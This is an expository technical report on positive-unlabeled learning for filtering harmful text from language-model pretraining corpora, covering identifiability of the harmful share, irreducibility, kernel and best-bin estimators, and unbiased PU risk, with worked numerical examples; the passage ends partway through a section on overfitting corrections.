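# Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Filtering Unsafe Content from Training Data

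## The filtering problem and the positive-unlabeled setting

Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning trains a classifier when only one of two classes has labeled examples. The training data consist of known members of the class being sought, called positives, and a large pool of unlabeled items that contains both positives and negatives. The survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020) gives medical records as an example. They list diagnosed diseases, but a patient without a diagnosis may still be ill.

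A developer who wants to remove harmful text from a pretraining corpus is in much the same position. The corpus is the large body of text, mostly from the web, on which a language model first trains. The developer may have a few thousand documents that experts know to be harmful. The corpus contains hundreds of millions of documents or more, nobody has read it through, and some unknown part of it is harmful too. This report examines whether the small set and the large corpus together are enough to find that part reliably.

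### Why developers filter before training

Common pretraining datasets contain toxic, abusive and even illegal content, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). A developer could leave this content in and train the finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that anyone who can download a model's weights can consistently undo existing safeguards with at most a few hundred steps of further training. Deleting the knowledge after training ("unlearning") is also hard. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) notes that existing methods struggle to remove harmful content fully without damaging other abilities. Filtering out harmful text before training leaves less harmful knowledge in the model to recover.

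Some filtering is already routine. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text, including text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The measures it lists against illegal content may include keyword rules, matching against known files and model-based classifiers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated removal of sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for later. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most developers rely on simple heuristics, such as lists of web addresses or explicit profanity, which remove only a small amount of harmful content. To remove more, they need a classifier trained on examples.

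### Why harmless examples are the hard part

Positive examples tend to accumulate as a by-product of other work. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove text related to biological weapons and could start from 24,453 documents that other researchers had collected.

Negative examples are easy to find because nearly everything is one, but for the same reason a representative set is hard to collect. *PEBL*, a 2004 paper by Yu, Han and Chang on classifying web pages, uses personal homepages as an example. A fair sample of "non-homepages" would have to represent the entire internet minus homepages, and people who pick such examples by hand introduce biases without noticing.

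In filtering harmful text, the most important negatives are those that closely resemble the positives. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) separate "toxic" pages, which promote or enable harm, from "topical" ones, which discuss the same subjects neutrally, such as news of a riot or a clinical page on eating disorders. They estimate that toxic pages make up 2.1 to 4.1% of web corpora and topical pages 3.4 to 10.6%. A classifier whose negative examples were all recipes and football reports could easily flag every page that mentions suicide, including prevention advice. Careful labeling also takes expert time. For a test set of only 491 pages, Mendu and colleagues had two specialists label every page independently and then discuss their disagreements.

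Sometimes a developer has no labeled examples of either class. Chen and colleagues found none for testing their classifiers of weapons-related text, so they had a language model write both harmful and harmless documents. The harmless ones were its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions. The classifier that did best on these synthetic documents made the filter worse when they added it as a second step on the real corpus, and they suspect that the synthetic text differed too much from actual web documents. A random sample of the corpus avoids that problem because it contains harmless text in its true proportions. It also contains some harmful text, which PU learning methods are designed to handle.

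### Definitions and a worked example

The unlabeled pool is a mixture. Write α for the harmful share, the fraction of the pool that is harmful; the technical literature calls it the class prior or mixture proportion. If p₊(x) is the probability of meeting document x among harmful documents and p₋(x) the probability among harmless ones, then in the pool as a whole

p(x) = α p₊(x) + (1 − α) p₋(x).

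The labeled positives, if representative, are a sample from p₊, and the pool is a sample from p. Neither α nor p₋ is directly observable.

A hypothetical corpus of 10 million documents contains 100,000 harmful ones, or 1%. The harmful class has two subclasses, with 60,000 documents of hate speech and 40,000 of instructions for fraud. The developer has 1,000 labeled harmful documents but does not know how many the corpus contains or how they divide between the subclasses. The 1% is invented, but it is of the same order of magnitude as the shares that Mendu and colleagues report.

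Three rates describe how a filter performs on such a corpus:

- Recall is the share of harmful documents that the filter removes.
- Precision is the share of removed documents that are harmful.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that the filter removes.

Suppose the filter has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It removes 90,000 of the 100,000 harmful documents, but also 99,000 of the 9.9 million harmless ones. Its precision is therefore 90,000 / 189,000, or about 48%, so more than half of what it removes is harmless. The other 10,000 harmful documents stay in the corpus, and the recall rate doesn't determine which ones they are. They could be 6,000 documents of hate speech and 4,000 of fraud instructions, or they could all be fraud instructions, in which case the filter would have missed a quarter of that subclass.

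The low precision comes from the rarity of harm. The same filter on corpora with other harmful shares gives very different results:

| Harmful share (α) | Harmful documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 360,000 | 96,000 | 79% |
| 1% | 90,000 | 99,000 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 99,900 | 8% |

To reach 90% precision at α = 1% and the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because the filter in the example classifies 98.9% of documents correctly, while a filter that removed nothing would score 99%.

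The 99,000 harmless documents lost out of 10 million are probably not a random 1% of the harmless text. If they were, losing them might not matter much. When Mendu and colleagues examined the harmless pages their classifier had wrongly flagged, they found that most merely reported on hate or violence. A filter with these errors removes a much larger share of journalism and medical advice than of recipes.

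### Estimating, ranking and removing

Finding the harmful part of a corpus is three separate jobs, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

A developer who learned that α is exactly 1% would know that the corpus contains 100,000 harmful documents, but not which ones they are. Informed guesses at α can also be well off. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) uses a pool of 4,906 protein records. Domain knowledge suggested that about 10% of them were positive, but a manual search had found 348, or 7%.

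Ranking documents by likely harm does not require α, because the order stays the same whatever the overall share of harmful documents. A useful ranking can still have mostly harmless documents near the top. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) ranked web documents with a language model and had people read samples. Readers judged 9.43% of the documents proposed for removal to be harmful, against 0.66% of those proposed for keeping. Harmful documents were about fourteen times as common in the removal group, but roughly nine in ten documents in that group were still not harmful.

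Developers choose what to remove by setting a threshold on the ranking, and the right threshold depends on how bad it is to keep a harmful document compared with deleting a harmless one. Chen and colleagues tried a range of thresholds, each with a different tradeoff between removing dangerous knowledge and keeping useful knowledge. Even a perfect ranking doesn't determine the threshold. If all 100,000 harmful documents were at the top of the list, a developer who believed that α was 2% and removed that share would also delete 100,000 harmless documents, while one who believed it was 0.5% would leave 50,000 harmful ones in.

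A small identity connects the three:

precision = α × recall / (share of the pool removed).

The developer can count the share of the pool removed, which is 1.89% in the example. They can also estimate recall by holding back some labeled positives from training and measuring how many the filter catches, provided those positives are representative. Precision also depends on α, which the developer can't determine from these counts. With recall at 90% and 1.89% of the pool removed, precision is 24% if α is 0.5%, 48% if α is 1%, and 95% if α is 2%.

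### Two ways the data can arise

PU data come in two forms, and the meaning of "unlabeled" differs between them.

In the single-training-set setting, reviewers label some of the positives in one dataset, and the remaining documents form the unlabeled pool. Labeling therefore lowers the pool's harmful share. Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk (2023) derive this share in *Single-sample Versus Case-control Sampling Scheme for Positive Unlabeled Data*. If π is the harmful share of the whole dataset and c is the fraction of harmful documents with a label, the harmful share of the pool is π(1 − c)/(1 − πc). If reviewers had found the 1,000 labeled documents inside the example corpus, the remaining pool would contain 99,000 harmful documents out of 9,999,000, or 0.99%. If they had found and labeled 90,000, the share would fall to 0.1%.

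In the case-control setting, the positives come from a separate source, and the pool is a sample of the whole population with nothing taken out. So the pool's harmful share stays at 1% no matter how many positives the developer collects elsewhere.

Corpus filtering usually has the case-control form, because the harmful examples and the corpus come from different sources. O'Brien and colleagues started with biology documents from an existing research dataset, while the text they wanted to clean was mostly a general web corpus. The single-training-set form would apply if reviewers had searched the corpus itself and labeled some of the harmful documents they found.

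When the labeled set is small, the arithmetic is nearly the same in both settings. Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk show that classifiers built for one setting can do markedly worse on data from the other, but the large differences appear when half or more of the positives are labeled. In the example, with 1,000 labels and 100,000 harmful documents, the labeled fraction is 1% in one setting and 0.99% in the other.

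Estimating α, the share of positives, requires an assumption about how the two classes overlap, however the data were collected. Elkan and Noto draw too sharp a contrast when they say that α can be estimated only in the single-training-set setting. Their own derivation relies on such an assumption, because it treats every labeled example as a document that could not have been negative. The usual assumption is irreducibility, which means roughly that harmless text does not contain the harmful distribution as a hidden component.

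Most of the theory assumes that labeled positives are a random sample of all positives, which is called the "selected completely at random" (SCAR) assumption. Positives from a separate source may violate it. For example, a thousand documents from someone else's research project may look quite unlike the harmful documents in the corpus.

### Origins

The theory dates from the late 1990s. Denis (1998), in *PAC Learning from Positive Statistical Queries*, showed that learning from positive examples requires extra information about the underlying distribution, and defined a formal model in which the learner also receives unlabeled examples. Letouzey, Denis and Gilleron (2000) turned the idea into an algorithm in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Examples*. According to the abstract of the later journal version, which has the same title, the learning problem "remains open" when the positive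 class is heavily underrepresented, a limitation that bears directly on corpus filtering.

Text classification researchers took up the problem in the early 2000s, about when the term "PU learning" appeared. In 2002, Liu, Lee and colleagues studied how to find the documents on one topic in a mixed collection in *Partially Supervised Classification of Text Documents*. Their theoretical result suggests choosing, among the classifiers that reach a given recall on the known positives, the one that flags the fewest documents in the mixed set. At a fixed recall, fewer flags can only mean fewer false positives, so this rule doesn't require knowing α, though the user still has to pick the recall. Yu and colleagues applied PU learning to web pages, using a random sample of the internet as the unlabeled pool. They also tried treating the whole pool as negative, which made the results considerably less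 accurate on pages from computer science departments.

Elkan and Noto showed in 2008 that, under SCAR, a model that learns to tell labeled from unlabeled documents outputs the true probability of being positive multiplied by a constant, so it already ranks documents correctly. On their protein records, two methods built on this result performed nearly as well as a classifier trained with every true label. With 100 false positives allowed, the better method found 92.4% of the positives, for a precision of about 96%. But positives made up 38% of the records in that test. With the same recall and false-positive rate in a pool where 1% are positive, precision would be about 30%.

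## Theory: can the harmful share be estimated?

Even with unlimited samples from the corpus and unlimited representative examples of harmful text, the developer in the worked example could not work out α, because many values would fit the same data. Every estimator therefore adds an assumption about harmless text, which the developer has no separate sample of.

### Why the data do not determine α

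With P_u for the distribution of the pool, P_p for harmful documents and P_n for harmless ones (and lower-case letters for the probability of a single document x), the earlier mixture formula becomes

P_u = αP_p + (1 − α)P_n.

The corpus gives P_u and the labeled positives give P_p, which leaves one equation with two unknowns, α and P_n. If we call a random half of the 100,000 harmful documents harmless, the "harmless" class has 9,950,000 documents, about 0.5% of them abuse and fraud instructions, and α drops from 1% to 0.5%. The pool and the distribution of the documents still called harmful are unchanged, so no sample could distinguish the two descriptions.

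Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, give the general form. For any γ between 0 and α,

The harmful share of the unlabeled data can't be determined from unlabeled data and harmful examples alone. Suppose the unlabeled distribution is P_u = αP_p + (1 − α)P_n, where α is the harmful share and P_p and P_n are the distributions of harmful and safe content. For any γ with 0 < γ ≤ α, the same distribution can be written as P_u = (α − γ)P_p + (1 − α + γ)P_n′, where P_n′ = [γP_p + (1 − α)P_n] / (1 − α + γ). A harmful share of α − γ therefore fits the data as well as α does, unless we make an assumption about P_n that rules out P_n′.

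At the extreme γ = α, the whole pool counts as harmless, so the harmful share is zero. In statistical terms, α is not identifiable.

### The ceiling on α, and irreducibility

There is a limit in the other direction. Raising α means subtracting more harmful text from the pool, and at some point the subtraction would take away more documents of some type than the pool contains. So the data do determine the largest possible harmful share, usually written κ. Since p_u(x) − κp_p(x) cannot be negative for any document,

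κ = inf p_u(x)/p_p(x),

where "inf", the infimum, is the greatest lower bound over all types of document that occur in the harmful class. In other words, κ is 1 divided by the highest density ratio that any type of document reaches. Substituting the mixture for p_u gives

κ = α + (1 − α) · inf p_n(x)/p_p(x).

The last infimum, which we call β, can't be negative, so κ is never below α, and the two are equal only if β is zero. Most estimators of α actually estimate κ, so they are accurate only to the extent that β is close to zero.

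Blanchard, Lee and Scott proposed β = 0 as an assumption in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (2010) and called it irreducibility. Sanderson and Scott restate the definition in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013). P_n is irreducible with respect to P_p if it does not equal γP_p + (1 − γ)Q for any distribution Q and any γ above zero. This means the distribution of harmless text must not contain a scaled-down copy of the entire harmful distribution. The two classes can still overlap a lot. In one of Sanderson and Scott's examples, the classes are normal distributions with different means, and the positive one is at least as wide as the other. Every value can come from either class, but p_n/p_p approaches zero far out on the positive side.

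The stronger anchor-set condition requires the ratio to reach zero. Some set of documents must make up a measurable part of the harmful class and never occur in the harmless one. Sanderson and Scott defend a condition of this kind for handwritten digits, where each digit has some instances written so clearly that nobody could mistake them for another digit.

*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted et al., 2023) proves an equivalent statement that is easier to apply to text. The type of document in the corpus that is most likely to be harmful has probability α/κ of being harmful. If that probability is only 80%, κ is 1.25 times α.

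### An overestimate of 40%

In the example corpus, α is 1%. Suppose half of all harmful text falls in an "explicit" region, such as pages full of slurs and threats, and that a classifier can recognize this region but make no finer distinctions. If no harmless text falls there, the region contains 50,000 of the 10 million documents, or 0.5% of the pool, and half of the labeled positives. Dividing the region's share of the pool by its share of the labeled positives gives 0.5% / 50% = 1%, which equals α.

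Now suppose that 0.2% of harmless documents also fall in the region, for example news reports that quote abuse at length. That adds 19,800 documents, so the region now makes up 0.698% of the pool and its ratio rises to 0.698% / 50%, or about 1.4%. The remaining documents make up 99.3% of the pool and include the other half of the harmful text, so their ratio is about 199%. The infimum is therefore the explicit region's ratio, and κ is about 1.4%. The developer would conclude that the corpus contains almost 140,000 harmful documents when it contains 100,000.

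The overlap looks trivial, since 99.8% of harmless text stays out of the region. It matters because harmful text is so rare. The absolute error is (1 − α)β, and β here is 0.2% / 50% = 0.4%, so when α is small the estimate is about 0.4 percentage points too high whatever α is. Relative to α, the same overlap has very different effects:

| True α | κ | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.2% | 0.4% |
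| 10% | 10.4% | 3.6% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 400% |

At α = 1%, the overestimate stays under 10% only if no more than about 5,000 of the 9.9 million harmless documents fall in the explicit region.

The error carries over to anything the developer calculates from α. For the filter described earlier, using 1.4% in place of 1% raises the calculated precision from 48% to 66%, so the developer would think that a third of the deleted documents were harmless when it was more than half. (Unrepresentative labels can cause the opposite error and make α look too small.)

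### A kernel estimator

Applying the formula for κ to finite samples, by computing the ratio in many regions and taking the smallest, fails because a tiny region that happens to contain one labeled document and none from the pool has a ratio of zero. Blanchard, Lee and Scott added corrections for chance and proved that the corrected estimate converges to κ. *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari, 2016) describes a direct implementation of their method as computationally infeasible.

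Their own method avoids the search over regions. It starts from the fact that the harmless distribution is what remains after subtracting the harmful part from the pool and rescaling:

P_n = λP_u − (λ − 1)P_p, with λ = 1/(1 − α).

For α = 1%, λ is about 1.0101. The estimator tries different values of λ and checks whether the remainder could be a real distribution. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two documents are and in effect assigns each document a position in a space with very many dimensions. A distribution corresponds to the average position of its documents, so the method can calculate the remainder for any λ as a point in that space.

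If λ is too small, the remainder still contains some harmful text but is a valid distribution, so its distance from the set of valid distributions is zero. Once λ exceeds its true value, the remainder gives some types of document negative weight, and the distance grows. The true λ is therefore the largest value at which the distance is zero. The method approximates the valid distributions by weighted averages of the sampled documents and finds the distance by solving a standard optimization problem. Because of chance variation, the estimated distance begins to rise slightly below the true λ, so Ramaswamy and colleagues use binary search between 1 and 10 to find the λ at which the slope of the distance passes a threshold.

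They prove that the estimate converges to the true share under the anchor-set condition if the kernel is flexible enough. On samples of 400 to 3,200 items from six standard datasets, the method roughly matched or beat its competitors on all but one.

Ramaswamy and colleagues' method is poorly suited to a corpus with 1% harmful text. The published search stops once the interval is narrower than 0.04, so the smallest share it can return is about 3.4%. A finer search would lower that limit, but Ramaswamy and colleagues warn that the step must stay large compared with the numerical error in the distances. The method also compares every pair of documents, so it can only use a small sample of the pool. A sample of 3,000 documents would include about 30 harmful ones.

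### The best-bin estimator

Garg and colleagues reduce each document to a single number before estimating anything, which makes the method practical for large collections of text:

1. Train a classifier to tell labeled positives from unlabeled documents, and hold some of both back.
2. Score the held-back documents from 0 to 1.
3. For each threshold c, calculate q_p(c), the fraction of labeled positives that score at least c, and q_u(c), the same fraction for the pool.
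4. Choose the threshold with the smallest value of q_u(c)/q_p(c) plus a penalty for statistical uncertainty, which grows as q_p(c) shrinks.
5. Return q_u(c)/q_p(c) at that threshold as the estimate of α.

The documents above the chosen threshold are the "best bin". Garg and colleagues say the bin has the pure positive bin property if it contains no harmless documents, which is the anchor-set condition applied to the classifier's scores. The estimate then converges to α. Otherwise, it is too high by (1 − α)q_n(c)/q_p(c), where q_n(c) is the fraction of harmless documents above the threshold. Their main theorem also bounds the random error, which shrinks with the square root of the sample sizes and grows as the bin gets smaller. A stricter threshold therefore reduces the bias but increases the random error.

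When positives are rare, the penalty in step 4 can make the procedure choose a threshold that gives a worse estimate. Suppose the classifier in the example offers two thresholds. The strict one selects only the explicit region, where the ratio is 1.4%. The loose one gives the filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, where the ratio is 2.1%. With 1,000 held-back harmful documents, the full pool and 90% confidence, the penalty is 8.8 percentage points for the strict threshold and 4.9 for the loose one. This 3.9-point gap outweighs the 0.7-point gap between the ratios, so the procedure chooses the loose threshold and returns 2.1%, more than twice the true share. It would need about 34,000 held-back harmful documents to choose the strict threshold. Garg and colleagues also prove a tighter bound, in which the uncertainty from the labeled documents shrinks along with the ratio. With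 a penalty based on that bound, the procedure would choose the strict threshold even with 1,000 documents.

In the main experiments, half of the unlabeled pool was positive. On IMDb film reviews, with favorable reviews as the positive class, the best-bin estimate was off by 1.1 percentage points on average. The older estimator from Elkan and Noto, which is exact only if the classes don't overlap, was off by 12 points. Image data were harder, with an error of 9.1 points on one task that divided ten kinds of object into two groups. When the researchers deliberately made the classes overlap by putting some handwritten digits in both, the error was 10 points.

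These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers used true labels to decide when to stop training the classifier. If training runs too long, a neural network gradually memorizes the positives in the pool as negatives, and the estimate gets worse. Their full procedure alternates between estimating α and retraining the classifier without the unlabeled documents that look most positive. It did not need true labels to decide when to stop, and it reduced the three errors to 0.8, 2.6 and 3.5 points. If α were 1%, even an error of 0.8 points would be 80% of the true value, although errors measured at 50% may not apply to such low shares.

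### Why convergence can be arbitrarily slow

Irreducibility guarantees that the estimate is right with unlimited data, but sets no limit on how much data a given accuracy takes. Suppose a classifier's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for harmless documents and on 2 for harmful ones. Irreducibility holds, because p_n/p_p approaches zero at high scores. With α = 1% and 1,000 labeled documents, the ratio q_u/q_p behaves as follows:

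| Threshold | Labeled documents above it | Estimate of α |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 159 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 23 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.0% |

The estimate gets close to 1% only where it is based on very few labeled documents. With 23 documents, chance alone produces an error of about 20%.

Bell curves are a fairly easy case. *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) explains that irreducibility only requires the ratio to approach zero somewhere, however slowly. No matter how large the sample is, some distributions satisfy the assumption and still produce an estimate that is far off.

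An anchor set removes this problem. Yao and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Scott that the original estimator's error then shrinks at a rate of √(log n / n), where n is the size of the smaller sample. In the example, if the explicit region contained no harmless text and the developer knew where it was, 1,000 labeled documents would be enough to estimate that region's share of the harmful text to within about 3%. The error from a few news reports is much larger, at 40%. Collecting more examples of the same kind would reduce the 3% error but not the 40% error.

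### Replacing irreducibility with something else

Yao and colleagues tried to reduce the bias without new information by redefining the classes so that an anchor set exists. They take the region where harmless text is rarest relative to harmful text and count everything in it as positive, so the new "harmless" class is absent from the region by construction. In the example, this would move the 19,800 news reports into the positive class, and an estimator would return 1.2%, the correct share of the new class. That is still too high for the original class, but closer to its true share than 1.4%.

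The practical version can't move only harmless documents, because those haven't been identified. Instead, it copies the 10% of the pool sample that looks most positive into the positive sample. On nine real datasets, this modestly lowered the average error of all five estimators tested. The best estimator's error fell from 11.6 to 10 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues point out that the theorems don't cover the practical version, and that it underestimates the share when irreducibility holds. The 10% rule is also an odd choice for a corpus in which 1% of documents are harmful, since at least nine in ten of the copied documents would be harmless.

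Zhu and colleagues ask for extra knowledge instead. Their examples of irreducibility failing include a detector looking for radioactive cesium, where ordinary background radiation covers every energy that the cesium emits. No reading can come only from the source, much as there may be no abusive phrase that journalists never quote. But if someone knows the highest probability of harm, s, within some region, then

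α = s × inf p_u(x)/p_p(x),

with the infimum taken over that region alone.

A developer could get this knowledge by reading documents from the explicit region. There, 50,000 of the 69,800 documents (71.6%) are harmful, which gives α = 0.716 × 1.396% = 1%. Reading 500 random documents from the region would measure the 71.6% to within about 2 percentage points. After including the uncertainty from using 1,000 labeled positives, the developer would know α to within about 4% of its value. Reaching the same accuracy with random documents from the whole corpus would require reading more than 50,000, because only one in a hundred is harmful. Unlike that random sample, however, the estimate from the explicit region relies on the labeled set being representative.

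A rough upper bound also helps. If the developer knew only that at most 85% of the region was harmful, the estimate would fall from 1.4% to 1.2%. Zhu and colleagues prove that such a bound never increases the bias. Their method randomly discards part of the pool in the region to match the bound, applies an existing estimator to the rest, and scales the result back to the full pool. In tests with four estimators on ten tasks that violated irreducibility, it reduced the average error in 38 of 40 comparisons. However, the true shares ranged from 10% to 75%, and the smallest average error for any task was 1.3 percentage points.

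Other researchers replace irreducibility with assumptions about the structure of the data. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori, 2026) assumes that two features of a document are statistically independent within a class. Mixing two classes generally makes such features correlated, so the estimator subtracts positives from the pool until the correlation disappears. In tests on four datasets with true shares of 20%, 50% and 70%, its average errors were 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points, lower than those of three older methods on every dataset. The researchers made the features independent artificially for these tests, though they also found naturally independent pairs in medical and agricultural data.

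For web text, this would require two features that are independent across all harmless documents. The obvious candidates seem unlikely to meet this condition. Profanity and descriptions of violence, for instance, are both common in fiction and rare in recipes, so they are correlated in harmless text as well.

Unlike irreducibility, independence can be tested. Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026) note in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* that irreducibility generally can't be tested directly from unlabeled mixtures, because it concerns a component that nobody observes. Their method checks independence on held-out data, but it needs several mixtures of the same components in different proportions. News sites and forums would not meet this requirement, because their harmless text differs as well.

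Another option is to assume a formula relating the two classes. *Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Liu, Yeh and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the logarithm of the density ratio between harmless and labeled harmful text is a linear function of the document's features. Moving some harmful text into the harmless class would produce a sum of two such formulas, which does not fit the model, so α becomes identifiable. The paper also derives confidence intervals. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) uses a more flexible formula and proves that, for representative labels, the error of the estimated share follows a normal distribution in large samples. Such intervals reflect sampling error but not the chance that the formula is wrong. With α at 1%, a formula that misdescribed even a fraction of a percent of harmless text could affect the estimate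 as much as the news reports did.

### Quotation, satire, medical text and counter-speech

Irreducibility holds if at least one sizeable type of harmful document has no harmless counterparts, even if harmful and harmless text overlap elsewhere. For many kinds of abuse, this is plausible if the classifier processes whole documents, because a news report that quotes a threat also contains the surrounding reporting, and counter-speech that repeats a hateful claim usually contains a rebuttal. The assumption is much harder to defend if the classifier takes only short passages or word counts as input, because a quoted threat on its own is identical to the original.

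Satire is more difficult because whether a mock manifesto counts as harmful may depend on who published it and for whom, which may not be clear from the text. Medical writing raises a similar problem, since a toxicology page and a post encouraging self-harm can give the same facts about an overdose. For types of document on which informed reviewers would disagree, the probability of harm stays below 100% however good the classifier is. Such documents can't serve as an anchor set, but they don't make the estimate worse if a purer type exists.

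In practice, the size of the error depends on how pure the purest recognizable group is. Fewer than one in ten of the documents that Ngo and colleagues' filter flagged for removal were harmful. If an estimator could find no purer group, it would overstate α more than tenfold. A stricter threshold or a stronger classifier would probably find a purer group, and a modern language model should be much better at distinguishing a report about abuse from the abuse itself.

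The pure group need not cover every subclass. If some fraud instructions had no harmless counterpart, they could be enough to estimate α for the whole harmful class, including hate speech. If they were 0.2% of the pool and 20% of the labeled documents, α would be 0.2% / 20% = 1%. But this estimate would be correct only if they made up the same share of the labeled set as of the harmful text in the pool.

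## Theory: training a classifier without labeled negatives

A developer who can't determine α can still rank documents by how likely they are to be harmful, if the labeled documents are representative of all the harmful ones. The developer needs α only to turn the scores into probabilities and to work out how much harmless text a given threshold removes.

### Why the order comes out right

Under the SCAR assumption, every harmful document has the same chance c of carrying a label. Write y = 1 for a harmful document and s = 1 for a labeled one. Harmless documents never carry labels, so

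P(s = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 | x) · P(s = 1 | x, y = 1) = c · P(y = 1 | x).

Elkan and Noto based their 2008 result on this lemma. A classifier that treats unlabeled documents as negatives estimates the left-hand side, and dividing its output by c gives the probability of harm. Since c is the same for every document, dividing by it doesn't change the documents' ranking.

Suppose reviewers had found the 1,000 labeled documents inside the example corpus, so that c is 1%. A document that is certainly harmful then has a 1% chance of being labeled, and one that is 50% likely to be harmful has a 0.5% chance. No document should score above 1%, so the usual cutoff of 50% would flag nothing, even though the scores rank the documents correctly.

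If the labeled documents come from a separate source, Bayes' rule gives the equivalent formula:

P(harmful | x) = α · p_p(x)/p_u(x).

The fraction on the right is the density ratio. A classifier that trains on equal numbers of labeled and pool documents learns to output g = p_p/(p_p + p_u), so the density ratio is g/(1 − g). With α at 1%, the ideal scores are:

| Probability of harm | Density ratio | Classifier score |
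|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 50% |
| 10% | 10 | 90.9% |
| 50% | 50 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 90 | 98.9% |
| 100% | 100 | 99.0% |

Here a cutoff of 50% would flag every document with an above-average chance of being harmful, including a lot of harmless text. All documents that are more likely harmful than not score between 98.0% and 99.0%, so a small error in a score greatly changes the calculated probability. Elkan and Noto warn that their formulas apply only to classifiers whose outputs are accurate probabilities. Logistic regression usually meets this condition, while support vector machines and decision trees need an extra rescaling step. Errors that preserve the order of the scores change the calculated probabilities but not the ranking of documents.

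### What α is still needed for

A density ratio of 50 means a 50% probability of harm if α is 1%, but only 25% if α is 0.5%. So a developer who wants to remove everything that is more likely harmful than not has to know α.

A developer who wants to remove 90% of harmful text can set the threshold at the score that 90% of held-back labeled documents exceed. Bekker and Davis note that, under SCAR, training for a given recall with the unlabeled pool as negatives is equivalent to training with true labels. The developer still won't know the filter's precision, for the reason given in the introduction.

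Measuring a filter's performance as if the whole pool were harmless is also misleading. The filter from the introduction, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, flags 1.89% of the pool. Counting every flagged document as a false positive gives a rate of 1.89%, almost twice the true one, because nearly half of the flagged documents are harmful. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows how to correct such measures if α is known. With α = 1%, the corrected false-positive rate is (1.89% − 1% × 90%)/99% = 1%.

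### Estimating the error rate without negatives

The ranking result describes an ideal classifier. A real one has to learn from limited data by minimizing some measure of error, and the usual measure requires labeled examples of both classes. Let ℓ(f,+1) be the penalty for the classifier's score f on a document if that document is harmful, and ℓ(f,−1) the penalty if it is harmless. The average penalty, called the risk, is

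R(f) = αE_p[ℓ(f,+1)] + (1 − α)E_n[ℓ(f,−1)],

where E_p and E_n are averages over harmful and harmless documents. The developer can't calculate E_n directly. But the pool is a mixture of the two classes, so its average penalty is

E_u[ℓ(f,−1)] = αE_p[ℓ(f,−1)] + (1 − α)E_n[ℓ(f,−1)].

Solving for the last term and substituting gives

R(f) = αE_p[ℓ(f,+1)] − αE_p[ℓ(f,−1)] + E_u[ℓ(f,−1)].

Every average is now taken over either the labeled documents or the pool. The formula computes the loss as if the entire pool were harmless, then subtracts the loss this wrongly adds for the pool's harmful documents, which is estimated from the labeled ones. This is called the unbiased PU risk because, for any fixed classifier, the estimate is right on average, provided that SCAR holds and α is correct.

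We can check this formula on the filter from the introduction, using a penalty of 1 for each mistake. The filter misses 10% of harmful documents, which make up 1% of the pool, so the first term is 1% × 10% = 0.1%. It flags the other 90%, so the second term, which is subtracted, is 1% × 90% = 0.9%. The third term is the share of the whole pool that it flags, 1.89%. The total is 0.1% − 0.9% + 1.89% = 1.09%, which matches the 109,000 mistakes in 10 million documents.

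An error in α changes how heavily the formula penalizes missed harm. In 2014, du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed that if the developer uses an estimate α̂, missed harmful documents get the weight 2α̂ − α, when the correct weight is α. The best classifier under the distorted weights then flags documents above a different probability of harm. For a true α of 1%:

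| Estimate of α | Flags documents if the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.5% or less | (flags nothing) |
| 0.6% | 83% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 1.4% | 36% |
| 2.1% | 24% |

The last two rows use the overestimates from the previous section. Both make the filter remove more harmless text, but an underestimate by half is worse because it makes training useless. du Plessis and colleagues conclude that PU learning tends to be hard when positives are rare, and that it then requires an accurate estimate of α. However, none of these errors would change an ideal classifier's ranking, since they only move the cutoff.

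The developer cannot choose α by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest estimated risk. As *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) explains, setting α to 100% and flagging every document brings the estimated risk to zero.

### Why flexible networks need a correction

The last two terms of the unbiased risk together estimate the penalty on harmless documents, which can't be negative. Their estimate can be, because the two averages come from different samples. A large neural network can exploit this by memorizing which training documents have labels. It then scores every labeled document as harmful and every pool document as harmless, including the harmful ones. With α at 1% and a penalty of 1 per mistake, the unbiased risk prefers this network to a perfect classifier:

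| Classifier | Labeled documents flagged | Pool documents flagged | Estimated risk | True error on new documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Memorizes the labels | 100% | 0% | −1% | 1% |

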